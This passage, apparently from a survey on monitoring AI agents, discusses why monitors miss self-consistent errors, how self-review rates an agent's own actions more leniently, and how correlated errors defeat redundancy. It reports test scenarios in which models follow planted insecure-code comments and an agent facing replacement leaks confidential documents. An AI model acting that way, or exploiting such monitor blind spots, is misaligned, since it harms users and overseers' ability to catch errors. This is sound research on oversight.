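To improve on this, Tan and colleagues added a second model, the verifier. The verifier doesn't answer the question or write a critique. It reads the question and the first model's answer in a single pass, and a second probe, trained on the verifier's activations, scores the answer. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − *λ*) × own probe + *λ* × verifier's probe

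If the first model's probe gives an answer an error score of 0.2, the verifier's probe gives it 0.9, and *λ* is 0.5, the combined score is 0.55. Tan and colleagues chose the *λ* that worked best on separate validation questions.

In the example in the table above, the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83 for the probe trained on TriviaQA, and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the one trained on SciQ. Across all the tests, it added 0.05 to 0.10 when the probes were trained and tested on different sets of questions, and 0.01 to 0.08 when they were trained and tested on the same set. The verifier usually reduced the gap in AUROC between the two kinds of error, but never eliminated it.

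They also compared four verifiers on the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where the model's own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The two small verifiers do slightly worse than the model's own probe, but combining them with it still helps, so some of their mistakes must be different. With the large verifiers, the combination relies almost entirely on the verifier. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight on the original model's activations is zero. This helps developers whose agents run on closed models, because they then need only the verifier's activations.

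Tan and colleagues recommend a larger verifier from a different family. The evidence for using a larger verifier is stronger than the evidence for using a different family, because the two large verifiers differ by only 0.01 on one set of questions.

The reason for trying a second model was that different models seemed to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The overlap may be low partly because Llama-3.1-70B, which is five times the size, knows more of the answers. Other pairs of models share more of their errors, as a later section explains. Low overlap also doesn't guarantee detection. With Llama-3.1-70B as its verifier, Qwen2.5-14B's combined probe reached 0.93 on TriviaQA but only 0.81 on SciQ.

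### Repetition in newer models

These tests use short factual answers from older open models. Several 2026 studies check parts of the result on newer models, but they measure how often errors repeat, not whether a cross-model probe catches them.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test, five times each. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 per cent of 1,037 questions. When they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong answer every time, so taking each model's most common answer could correct few errors. For GPT-5, this corrected 18 answers and made no correct answer wrong. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35 to 45 per cent of questions, and taking their most common answer raised their scores by 4 to 5 percentage points.

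Agreement can also be high on questions that models often get wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. A smaller check on 48 of the questions included Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study. It reached that level of agreement on 88 per cent of the questions, and 36 per cent of those answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 was the most consistent model, but the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower error rate at high agreement, 20 per cent.

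Some of these errors may be less stable than they look. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's majority choice stayed the same on only 35 per cent of the questions. Resampling repeats the same prompt, so it can't show whether an answer depends on an irrelevant feature such as the order of the options. Ding also found a few questions that seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer in the key, which would make the models look worse than they are.

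Step-by-step reasoning before an answer may make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. Althoubi drew eight samples per question and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If six of the eight are wrong, with four giving one wrong answer and two giving another, that chance is (4×3 + 2×1) / (6×5), or 0.47.

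Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The figure also rose in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to questions the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. This restriction matters because a model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the remaining ones might be those that tend to lead it to one particular error.

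Reasoning made errors rarer as well as more alike, cutting the share of questions on which most samples were wrong from 37 to 14 per cent on average. Agreement between samples was still a good signal on average, with an AUROC of 0.92 on MATH-500 for the smaller model with reasoning on. That average includes both kinds of error, so it doesn't show the weakness that Tan and colleagues found when they separated them.

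Althoubi also found that counting expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", predicted the smaller model's errors with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, about chance, once the effect of answer length was removed. Longer answers contain more of these words, and harder questions tend to get longer answers. In a classifier that combined six signals, a higher probability on the answer tokens counted as evidence that the answer was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on. This reversal is limited evidence, because each signal's weight in such a classifier depends on the other five. But it fits Althoubi's explanation that the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the probability shows how firmly the model has committed to the answer rather than whether the answer is right.

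*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to known medical mistakes, after controlling for medical benchmark scores. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept. The finding may therefore help someone choose between models, but it doesn't help a monitor decide which action to stop.

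### From answers to actions

Measuring an agent's uncertainty about an action is harder than measuring it about an answer. Semantic entropy needs a test for whether two actions are the same, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the standard language-inference models don't provide one. Different database queries can return the same result, and identical calls can have different results if the environment changes between them.

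In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested the signals on tool calls before execution. Eight open models with up to 12 billion parameters wrote calls to satisfy single requests. Averaged over the models, the probability of the whole call gave an AUROC of 0.76, semantic entropy 0.72 and P(True) 0.68. So the ten extra samples that semantic entropy needs brought no clear benefit. Ye and colleagues did not separate self-consistent errors from the rest, so these averages could hide the same collapse. The models are also much smaller than those behind most working agents.

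Another option is to measure uncertainty about which tool to use. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) calculates the entropy over 17 possible actions (16 tools and a reply to the user). This avoids comparing wordings, but it ignores the arguments of a call. In the deletion example from the first section, the agent uses the same tool whether it cancels `ranker-eval` or `rank-eval-dana`. If its only doubt is about which job to cancel, this entropy is zero even in the split version, where eight of the twenty samples pick the right job.

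The same uncertainty signal can even mean opposite things depending on which program runs the agent's loop. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured the average token entropy of Gemma-4-31B-IT on a set of questions. Many of the long wrong runs had low entropy under OpenCode, but wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones under ZeroClaw. An alarm threshold that works with one program could therefore misclassify runs with another, even with the same model.

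### Agents that expect to succeed

Asking an agent how confident it is avoids having to compare actions. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of the same model then read the proposed fix, explored the code without running it, and estimated the probability that the fix was correct. In a variant, they told the second copy to look for bugs before estimating.

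| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Overestimation is a smaller problem than poor ranking. If GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates are 38 points too high on average, a developer can subtract 38 points from each. But this leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.58 and the estimates still barely separate good fixes from bad ones.

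Looking for bugs lowered the estimates of all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about as much on good fixes as on bad ones, which did little to help tell them apart. The other two models' estimates fell further on bad fixes, which does help, although with so few tasks the difference could be chance. One bad fix added a missing field to a list in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 per cent chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the field out, and gave it 25 per cent.

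Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before the work began and during it. For all three models, the early estimates separated successes from failures slightly better than those made after reading the fix, although the margins of error are wide. One explanation is that a plausible-looking fix is reassuring in itself. In one task, the estimate rose from 45 to 82 per cent after the reviewer saw the code, which was wrong. During the work, estimates fell in 97 per cent of Claude's runs and 71 per cent of GPT's, but they fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A monitor that treated falling confidence as a warning would therefore have interrupted nearly all of Claude's runs, including successful ones.

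These estimates concern whole programming tasks rather than single actions, and an agent might judge a single deletion better than an entire fix. They also come from models that had to put their confidence into words. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, instead measured what models did. Each of 17 models could answer a question itself or pass it to a simulated teammate, and the goal was to maximize the team's correct answers. Models tended to pass on questions where their own answers had been more uncertain, but the relationship was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation was at most about 0.5. Even a model that followed its own uncertainty perfectly would still choose to answer the questions on which it gives the same wrong answer every time.

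### Checking only when the agent is unsure

Weak uncertainty signals might still help decide when to call a better monitor. The main benefit would be saving computation, since checking every answer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation. If the agent's uncertainty could identify the cases worth checking, the larger model would run much less often.

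The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends a simple version called UALA as a starting point. The agent first tries to solve a problem by itself and calls a tool only if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In the unanimous version of the deletion example, the agent's uncertainty would be too low to make it look up who owns `ranker-eval`, although doing so would reveal the mistake.

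*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) applied the idea to agents that share clues to identify a culprit. A small classifier used the turn number and the entropy and related statistics of each agent's choices to estimate the agents' chance of success, and the game restarted if the estimate was too low. This raised the success rate by 4 to 11 percentage points across two versions of the game and three models, which shows that acting on agents' uncertainty can help. But if an agent would make the same wrong accusation every time, its entropy gives little reason to restart, and a restart would produce the same accusation.

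*Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier model only for questions in the middle range of self-consistency. The method draws ten samples from the first model, scores how well each pair agrees, and subtracts the average score from one to get a distance. It accepts the answer if the distance is below a lower threshold and rejects it if the distance is above an upper one. If the distance falls between the two, the method draws ten samples from the verifier and checks whether the two models agree.

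If every pair either agrees fully or not at all, a six-to-four split gives a distance of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, which is between the invented thresholds of 0.1 and 0.7.

| Ten samples from the first model | Distance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 | Accepted unchecked |
| Nine to one | 0.18 | Sent to the verifier |
| Six to four | 0.48 | Sent to the verifier |
| All different | 0.90 | Rejected unchecked |

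Every unanimous error is in the first row, so the verifier never checks it, and even a perfect verifier would miss it. With a lower threshold of 0.2, errors where the answers split nine to one would also pass unchecked. Xue and colleagues acknowledge this risk, writing that very consistent answers are "likely—though not guaranteed" to be free of invented content.

Checking only some of the questions worked well on average in tests on three sets of factual questions and 20 pairs of models. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, checking every question raised the AUROC by up to 0.07 to 0.10. The selective method kept 95 per cent of that gain while checking 72 to 87 per cent of the questions, and 70 per cent of it while checking fewer than half. When the verifier was weaker than the first model, checking only some of the questions worked better than checking all of them, presumably because a weak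 verifier often disagrees with correct answers. These results are averages over all errors, so they don't show how many unanimous errors the method missed.

Simple arithmetic gives a minimum for the miss rate of any such rule. Let *c* be the share of errors that the rule doesn't send for checking, and *m* the verifier's miss rate on those it does send. The overall miss rate is then

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*

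In the first section's example, four of the ten bad actions were unanimous, so *c* is 0.4. A verifier that misses a tenth of the bad actions sent to it gives an overall miss rate of 46 per cent, and a perfect verifier still gives 40 per cent.

The minimum can rise as agents improve. Suppose a better model makes 20 inconsistent errors instead of 60 but still makes 40 self-consistent ones, in line with the trend Tan and colleagues found. Then *c* rises from 40 to 67 per cent, while the rule calls the verifier less often and so seems cheaper to run. On the 1,037 law school questions, a rule that checked only split answers would have sent 5 to 11 per cent of the frontier models' answers to the verifier and skipped most of their errors.

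Which errors go unchecked depends on how the rule measures doubt. A rule based on repeated samples sends an action to the verifier when the samples disagree, even if the agent says it is certain, but not when they all agree, even if the agent says it is guessing. A rule based on stated confidence does the opposite. Checking whenever either measure shows doubt would catch more errors, but would still miss those that the agent repeats in every sample and rates as correct.

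Catching those errors requires checking actions for some reason other than the agent's doubt. *Think Before You Act*, for example, checks every call that would change something, however sure the agent is. A developer who can't check that many calls could check a random sample of the confident actions. Checking one in ten would catch at most a tenth of the unanimous errors, but it would let the developer estimate how many there are.

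## Reviewing an action in the same conversation or in a fresh one

A developer who wants to check actions regardless of how sure the agent is can most easily use the agent's own model as the reviewer. The developer can add a follow-up question to the conversation, such as "How risky was that?" This takes little extra compute because the model can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. The developer can also copy the action into a new conversation and ask the same model there. If the weights and the evidence are the same in both cases, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the context.

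### The same action in three places

Khullar and colleagues measured this difference by having a model rate an action in the three formats from the first section: in the same turn, in a later turn (the previous-turn format) or in a fresh context. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably in the same turn or a later turn than in a fresh context.

The researchers also varied where the action came from. In on-policy tests, the model rated an action it had generated itself. In off-policy tests, it rated a fixed action from another source, which the researchers could paste into the conversation as if the model had written it.

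The main experiments used four datasets:

- For code correctness, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how correct the patches were. Test suites then showed which patches worked.
- For code risk, the researchers planted comments in the code, posing as notes from its maintainers, that asked for insecure programming. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
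- For computer use, models rated the risk of actions in 200 fixed scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- For email, an agent facing replacement could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, by the researchers' count (their list names eleven).

For code correctness, ratings made in a fresh context had an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when models rated their own patches in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 0.89 when they did so in the same turn. If we pair each failing patch with each passing one, the fresh-context ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order, and the same-turn ratings put about 11 in 100 in the wrong order. The order got worse because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

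The bias also affected decisions, and in one setting it made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed one of the planted comments. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Such reversals were occasional, and those in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* describes a milder case where models that had been made to click a phishing link rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

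The AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues described in the previous section, a separate copy of the agent's model also reviewed its code, but its estimates reached only 0.51 to 0.58 without special instructions. Differences in tasks and models may explain part of the gap. Khullar and colleagues are also inconsistent about which model rated the patches. In their text, the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4, but in a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code for comparison. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, noticed that nearly all the other models gave GPT-5's patches worse scores than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings contained much signal. The direction of the bias, which recurs across several datasets, therefore seems more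 reliable than the exact AUROCs.

### Why fixed examples can hide the bias

When the patches came from another model, both self-review formats also had an AUROC of 0.99. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on stored patches would conclude that a follow-up question works as well as a fresh context, and would discover the difference only when the agent was in use.

These invented ratings for ten wrong patches show what could happen if the developer accepts any patch rated 5 or higher and the agent rates its own wrong patches two points higher than the stored ones.

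| Wrong patches | Ratings | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stored, from another model | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 6 | 1 |
| The agent's own, in use | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 8 | 7 |

The miss rate rises from 10 to 70 per cent, although the developer has changed neither the model nor the threshold. Raising the threshold to 7 would offset the two-point rise in the ratings of bad patches, but the agent would then reject some good patches that it used to accept, because their ratings rise by less than two points.

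Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's code as well as their own, and found that the previous-turn format raised ratings mostly when a model was rating its own code. This suggests that the format doesn't just make models more generous, since greater generosity would raise ratings of every model's code.

Fixed examples can still reveal the bias, however, as the computer-use scenarios did by producing substantial shifts. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, the average rating became more lenient for three of ten models and harsher for seven when the essay appeared as the model's own. A developer therefore can't correct a test on fixed examples by subtracting a standard amount. The test has to use actions the agent generates itself, in the conversation format it will use in practice.

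### Labels, visible answers and longer reasoning

Telling a model that it wrote an action had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed a model the same insecure patches in a fresh context, described as its own work, as another model's work, or with no author given. The average ratings were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

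Labels may matter more in other tasks. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave higher ratings to texts labelled as their own, while labelling a text as another's made no clear difference for either model. These judges rated writing rather than the safety of code. Still, a reviewer in a fresh context rarely needs to know who proposed an action, so a developer can avoid the risk of this bias by not telling it.

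A label can also weaken a bias that the conversation has created. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let them change their answer (*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). The second prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx", and sometimes added advice from a fictional second model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer.

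The model wasn't simply copying its first answer, because when the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong one on an easy task about even numbers, it changed the wrong answer 74.5 per cent of the time. The bias disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. The model then changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. This is consistent with the weak effect of labels on the insecure patches. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a fresh context may not commit it to the answer, even if attributing an answer to another model can remove an existing commitment.

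The same effect appears in stated confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models were up to 26 per cent more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as user input reduced the overconfidence without retraining. Kumaran (2026) suggests in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that this happens because stated confidence reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer more than whether the answer is right. If that also holds for tool calls, an agent's stated confidence in an action it has just taken would partly reflect the fact that it took the action.

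Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the harmfulness of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. The bias sometimes weakened after long reasoning, possibly because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had produced the action.

### Correcting other people's errors but not one's own

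A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to fix it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, a wrong statement such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1 appeared in the model's own reply, and the model could continue from there. In the other, the statement appeared in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. Tsui calculated a "self-correction blind spot" from how often the model reached the right answer in each condition:

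blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

For example, a model that succeeds 28 per cent of the time in the first condition and 80 per cent in the second has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65 per cent.

The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The errors ranged from slips in trivial questions to flawed solutions to maths problems. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models on which the test could be run, had a blind spot of 41.4 per cent. Missing knowledge can't explain these gaps, because the models could correct the same errors in a user's message.

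Tsui attributes the blind spot largely to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contained no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example contained 30 or more of these words in two of the three datasets written by reasoning models. Training a Llama model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Models trained to reason had little or no blind spot.

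Two differences suggest that this problem is at least partly separate from self-attribution bias, though the two look alike. Self-attribution bias persisted in reasoning models. It was also usually weak for fixed examples, whereas Tsui planted every error in the main test rather than using the models' own.

The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating in every format. When the error was in the model's own reply, Tsui did not ask the model to check anything, and it could end its turn. The blind spot therefore measures whether a model starts to correct an error unprompted, while self-attribution bias measures how it judges an action when asked. A follow-up question might fix much of the blind spot, as adding "Wait" does, and still leave the self-attribution bias.

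### When judges prefer their own answers

A third line of research tests whether a model judging two texts favours the one it wrote. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than other texts that human annotators consider equally good. Three models could tell their own text from others' more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the strength of their self-preference changed with that ability.

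A judge's preference for its own answers isn't necessarily a bias, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) addressed this by using maths, coding and multiple-choice tasks with checkable answers, so that researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other one is right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this comparison exaggerates self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, and it might then vote for any plausible wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked it to judge again. They count it as self-preference only if the judge is more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for the other model's.

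On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5 per cent chance of winning, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The larger Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4 per cent chance, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained after correcting for the preference for other models' wrong answers. Those answers may have been easier or harder to recognise as wrong than the judge's own, but stricter matching gave similar results.

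The three lines of research control for different things:

| Research | Kept the same | Varied | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | The action | Its place in the conversation | The rating when asked |
| Tsui | The error | Own reply or user's message | Whether the model reaches the right answer |
| Roytburg and colleagues | The question, and that the answer is wrong | Who wrote the wrong answer | The chance of voting for it |

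Self-preference can occur in a fresh context, where the judge sees both answers as new material, so moving an action to a new conversation won't necessarily remove it. However, in the comparisons Khullar and colleagues discuss in their post, models in a fresh context were hardly more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. The larger concern for an action monitor is therefore that it may be unable to recognise an error, whichever model made it.

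### Errors that survive a fresh context

A fresh context removes the model's earlier commitment but doesn't add knowledge. Tsui tested this with errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. A better prompt might have helped the models recognise more, so these figures are a minimum for the share they had the knowledge to catch. The results still suggest that a new conversation alone exposes only a small share of a model's natural errors.

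When a model is explicitly told to review, a fresh session doesn't guarantee a much better result. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find them. Reviews in a fresh session found 27 per cent of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28 per cent. The fresh reviews had fewer false findings, but the difference on a score combining both measures could have been due to chance. They did clearly better than a second review in the same session, which found 23 per cent.

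Song originally reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that claim after discovering that the records of one run could not be verified. The test also used fixed examples with planted errors, so it may understate how much a fresh context helps with errors the model has made itself.

A new context can also remove information that the reviewer needs. A reviewer that sees only a deletion command can't tell whether the user asked for it. Khullar and colleagues recommend including the transcript with the action in the new context. The transcript may include the agent's arguments for the action, which some deployed monitors hide, as a later section explains.

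In the deletion example, if the user asks the agent whether `ranker-eval` was the right job to delete, the agent's earlier choice may make it rate the deletion too favourably. A copy of the model in a fresh context has made no earlier choice, and it may object that the user never named a job. But if asked which job the user meant, the copy will probably choose `ranker-eval` again, because it reads the same two job names and, in the unanimous version, the model chose this colleague's job in all twenty samples. A different model might choose correctly, though it could also make the same error.

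## When the monitor shares the agent's errors

A monitor built on a different model may still err on the same tasks as the agent. How often it does depends on the agent's error rate *e₁*, the error rate *e₂* the monitor would have if it did the tasks itself, and the correlation *ρ* between their errors.

### The chance that both are wrong

Give each model a 1 for every task it gets wrong and a 0 for every task it gets right. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

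*ρ* = (P(both wrong) − *e₁e₂*) / √(*e₁*(1 − *e₁*)*e₂*(1 − *e₂*))

Independent models would both be wrong with probability *e₁e₂*, so the numerator is the excess of joint errors over that. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = *e₁e₂* + *ρ*√(*e₁*(1 − *e₁*)*e₂*(1 − *e₂*))

Suppose the agent and the monitor are each wrong on 10 per cent of tasks. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 1 per cent of tasks, so the monitor shares a tenth of the agent's errors. If the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of tasks (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055), so the monitor shares 55 per cent of the agent's errors.

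Making both models more accurate may only slightly reduce the fraction of the agent's errors that the monitor shares if the correlation between their errors stays the same. When both error rates equal *e*, that fraction is *e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*), where *ρ* is the correlation. If both rates fall from 10 to 1 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, the fraction only falls from 55 to 50.5 per cent.

Reading this fraction as a miss rate assumes that the monitor misses exactly the errors it would make itself. This overstates the miss rate if the two models make different errors on the same task, because the monitor may then object to the agent's choice, or if recognising a bad action is easier than choosing a good one. It understates the miss rate if the monitor would have chosen correctly but approves the bad action anyway, perhaps because the agent has explained it persuasively.

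### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers relied on uncorrelated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the majority output is used. The method's promised reliability assumes that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

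Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran a million random cases through all 27 and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Twenty-three programs succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255.

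Some pairs were much worse than this total suggests. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million cases and version 20 on 936, so independent failures would have coincided on about 0.3 cases. But version 20 failed on all 323 cases where version 8 failed. Comparing their outputs could have exposed version 8's failures only where version 20 gave a different wrong answer. The same comparison would have exposed all 613 of version 20's failures where version 8 was right. The correlation between the two programs' failures is about 0.59 in both directions, so a developer can't tell from the correlation alone which of two models should monitor the other.

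Some of the shared failures came from the same mistake in reasoning. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that others had made. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation also holds for language models, the errors that remain after extensive training and testing may be the ones that models are most likely to share.

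Knight and Leveson answered criticism of the experiment from proponents of N-version programming in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They say they tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their original paper claims only that calculations that assume independence can overstate the benefit of redundancy, not that redundancy is useless. It also covers a single small application.

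### Why a second sample is needed

A model of human confidence shows what a monitor needs before it can overrule an agent. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider an observer who judges whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The observer answers "right" if *X*_act, a noisy sample of evidence, is positive. The sample averages −1 when the motion is to the left and +1 when it is to the right. The observer then states the probability that the answer was correct.

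In the simplest version, confidence rests on the same sample as the action. If both directions are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|*X*_act|))

Suppose the motion is to the right but the sample is −0.3. The observer wrongly answers "left" with a confidence of 65 per cent. No sample can give a confidence below 50 per cent, because |*X*_act| is never negative. The observer would think "left" was probably wrong only if the sample favoured "right", but then the observer would have answered "right".

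The second-order model adds a separate sample for the confidence judgement, *X*_conf, which has its own noise and a correlation *r* with the first sample. The observer combines this second sample with the action taken and knowledge of how reliable such actions are. With a noise level of 1, actions are right 84 per cent of the time, so answering "left" is itself evidence for "left", at odds of about 5.3 to 1.

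Suppose the samples are uncorrelated. If the second sample, *X*_conf, is 1.5, it favours "right" by 20 to 1. Combined with the action, the odds are 3.8 to 1 for "right", so the observer's confidence in the answer "left" drops to 21 per cent and it detects the error. If *X*_conf is only 0.5, it favours "right" by 2.7 to 1, which isn't enough to outweigh the action. Confidence in "left" is then 66 per cent, and the observer misses the error.

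Applying the formula to all errors, with both noise levels at 1, shows how much the correlation matters. The observer detects 57 per cent of errors at *r* = 0, 34 per cent at *r* = 0.5, 13 per cent at *r* = 0.9 and none at *r* = 1. But halving the noise in the second sample raises the first two figures to 94 and 92 per cent. A much better second sample can therefore make up for a moderate correlation. (Here *r* is a correlation between samples of evidence and not between errors, so these figures don't translate directly into the earlier formula.)

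Fleming and Daw introduce the calculation with two people, one who acts and one who rates the action, and argue that people judge their own decisions in the same way. A monitor has the role of the second person. If it runs the agent's own model on the agent's own transcript, it is close to the case where *r* = 1. Its confidence in the action can fall, but it has little evidence for a different one.

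The model also suggests that confident errors are harder to catch in reliable agents. The more often an agent is right, the stronger the evidence a monitor should need before it objects, so it will miss confident errors that raise only moderate doubt. The monitor should still take the agent's action into account. In two experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* found that people were better at telling their correct decisions from their errors when they knew which action they had taken, as the model predicts.

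### When checking is easier than doing

A monitor may also recognise errors on tasks it couldn't do itself. A completed Sudoku, for example, is much quicker to check than to solve. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked for this difference between checking and solving across 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They asked models to judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family and those of models from other families.

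"Verifier gain" measures the benefit of using a verifier. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82 per cent are correct, so the gain is 22 percentage points.

Gains were highest on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths problems. They were lower on matrix multiplication, which has no such shortcut for checking answers, and on questions about science, social science and common sense, where rejecting a wrong answer takes much the same knowledge as giving the right one. Choosing between `ranker-eval` and `rank-eval-dana` by name belongs in this second group. No rule makes it easier to reject the colleague's job than to avoid choosing it in the first place, so a monitor that would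 have made the same wrong choice will probably approve it.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved problems better were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family and slightly less likely to accept them from others. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were textually similar to their own.

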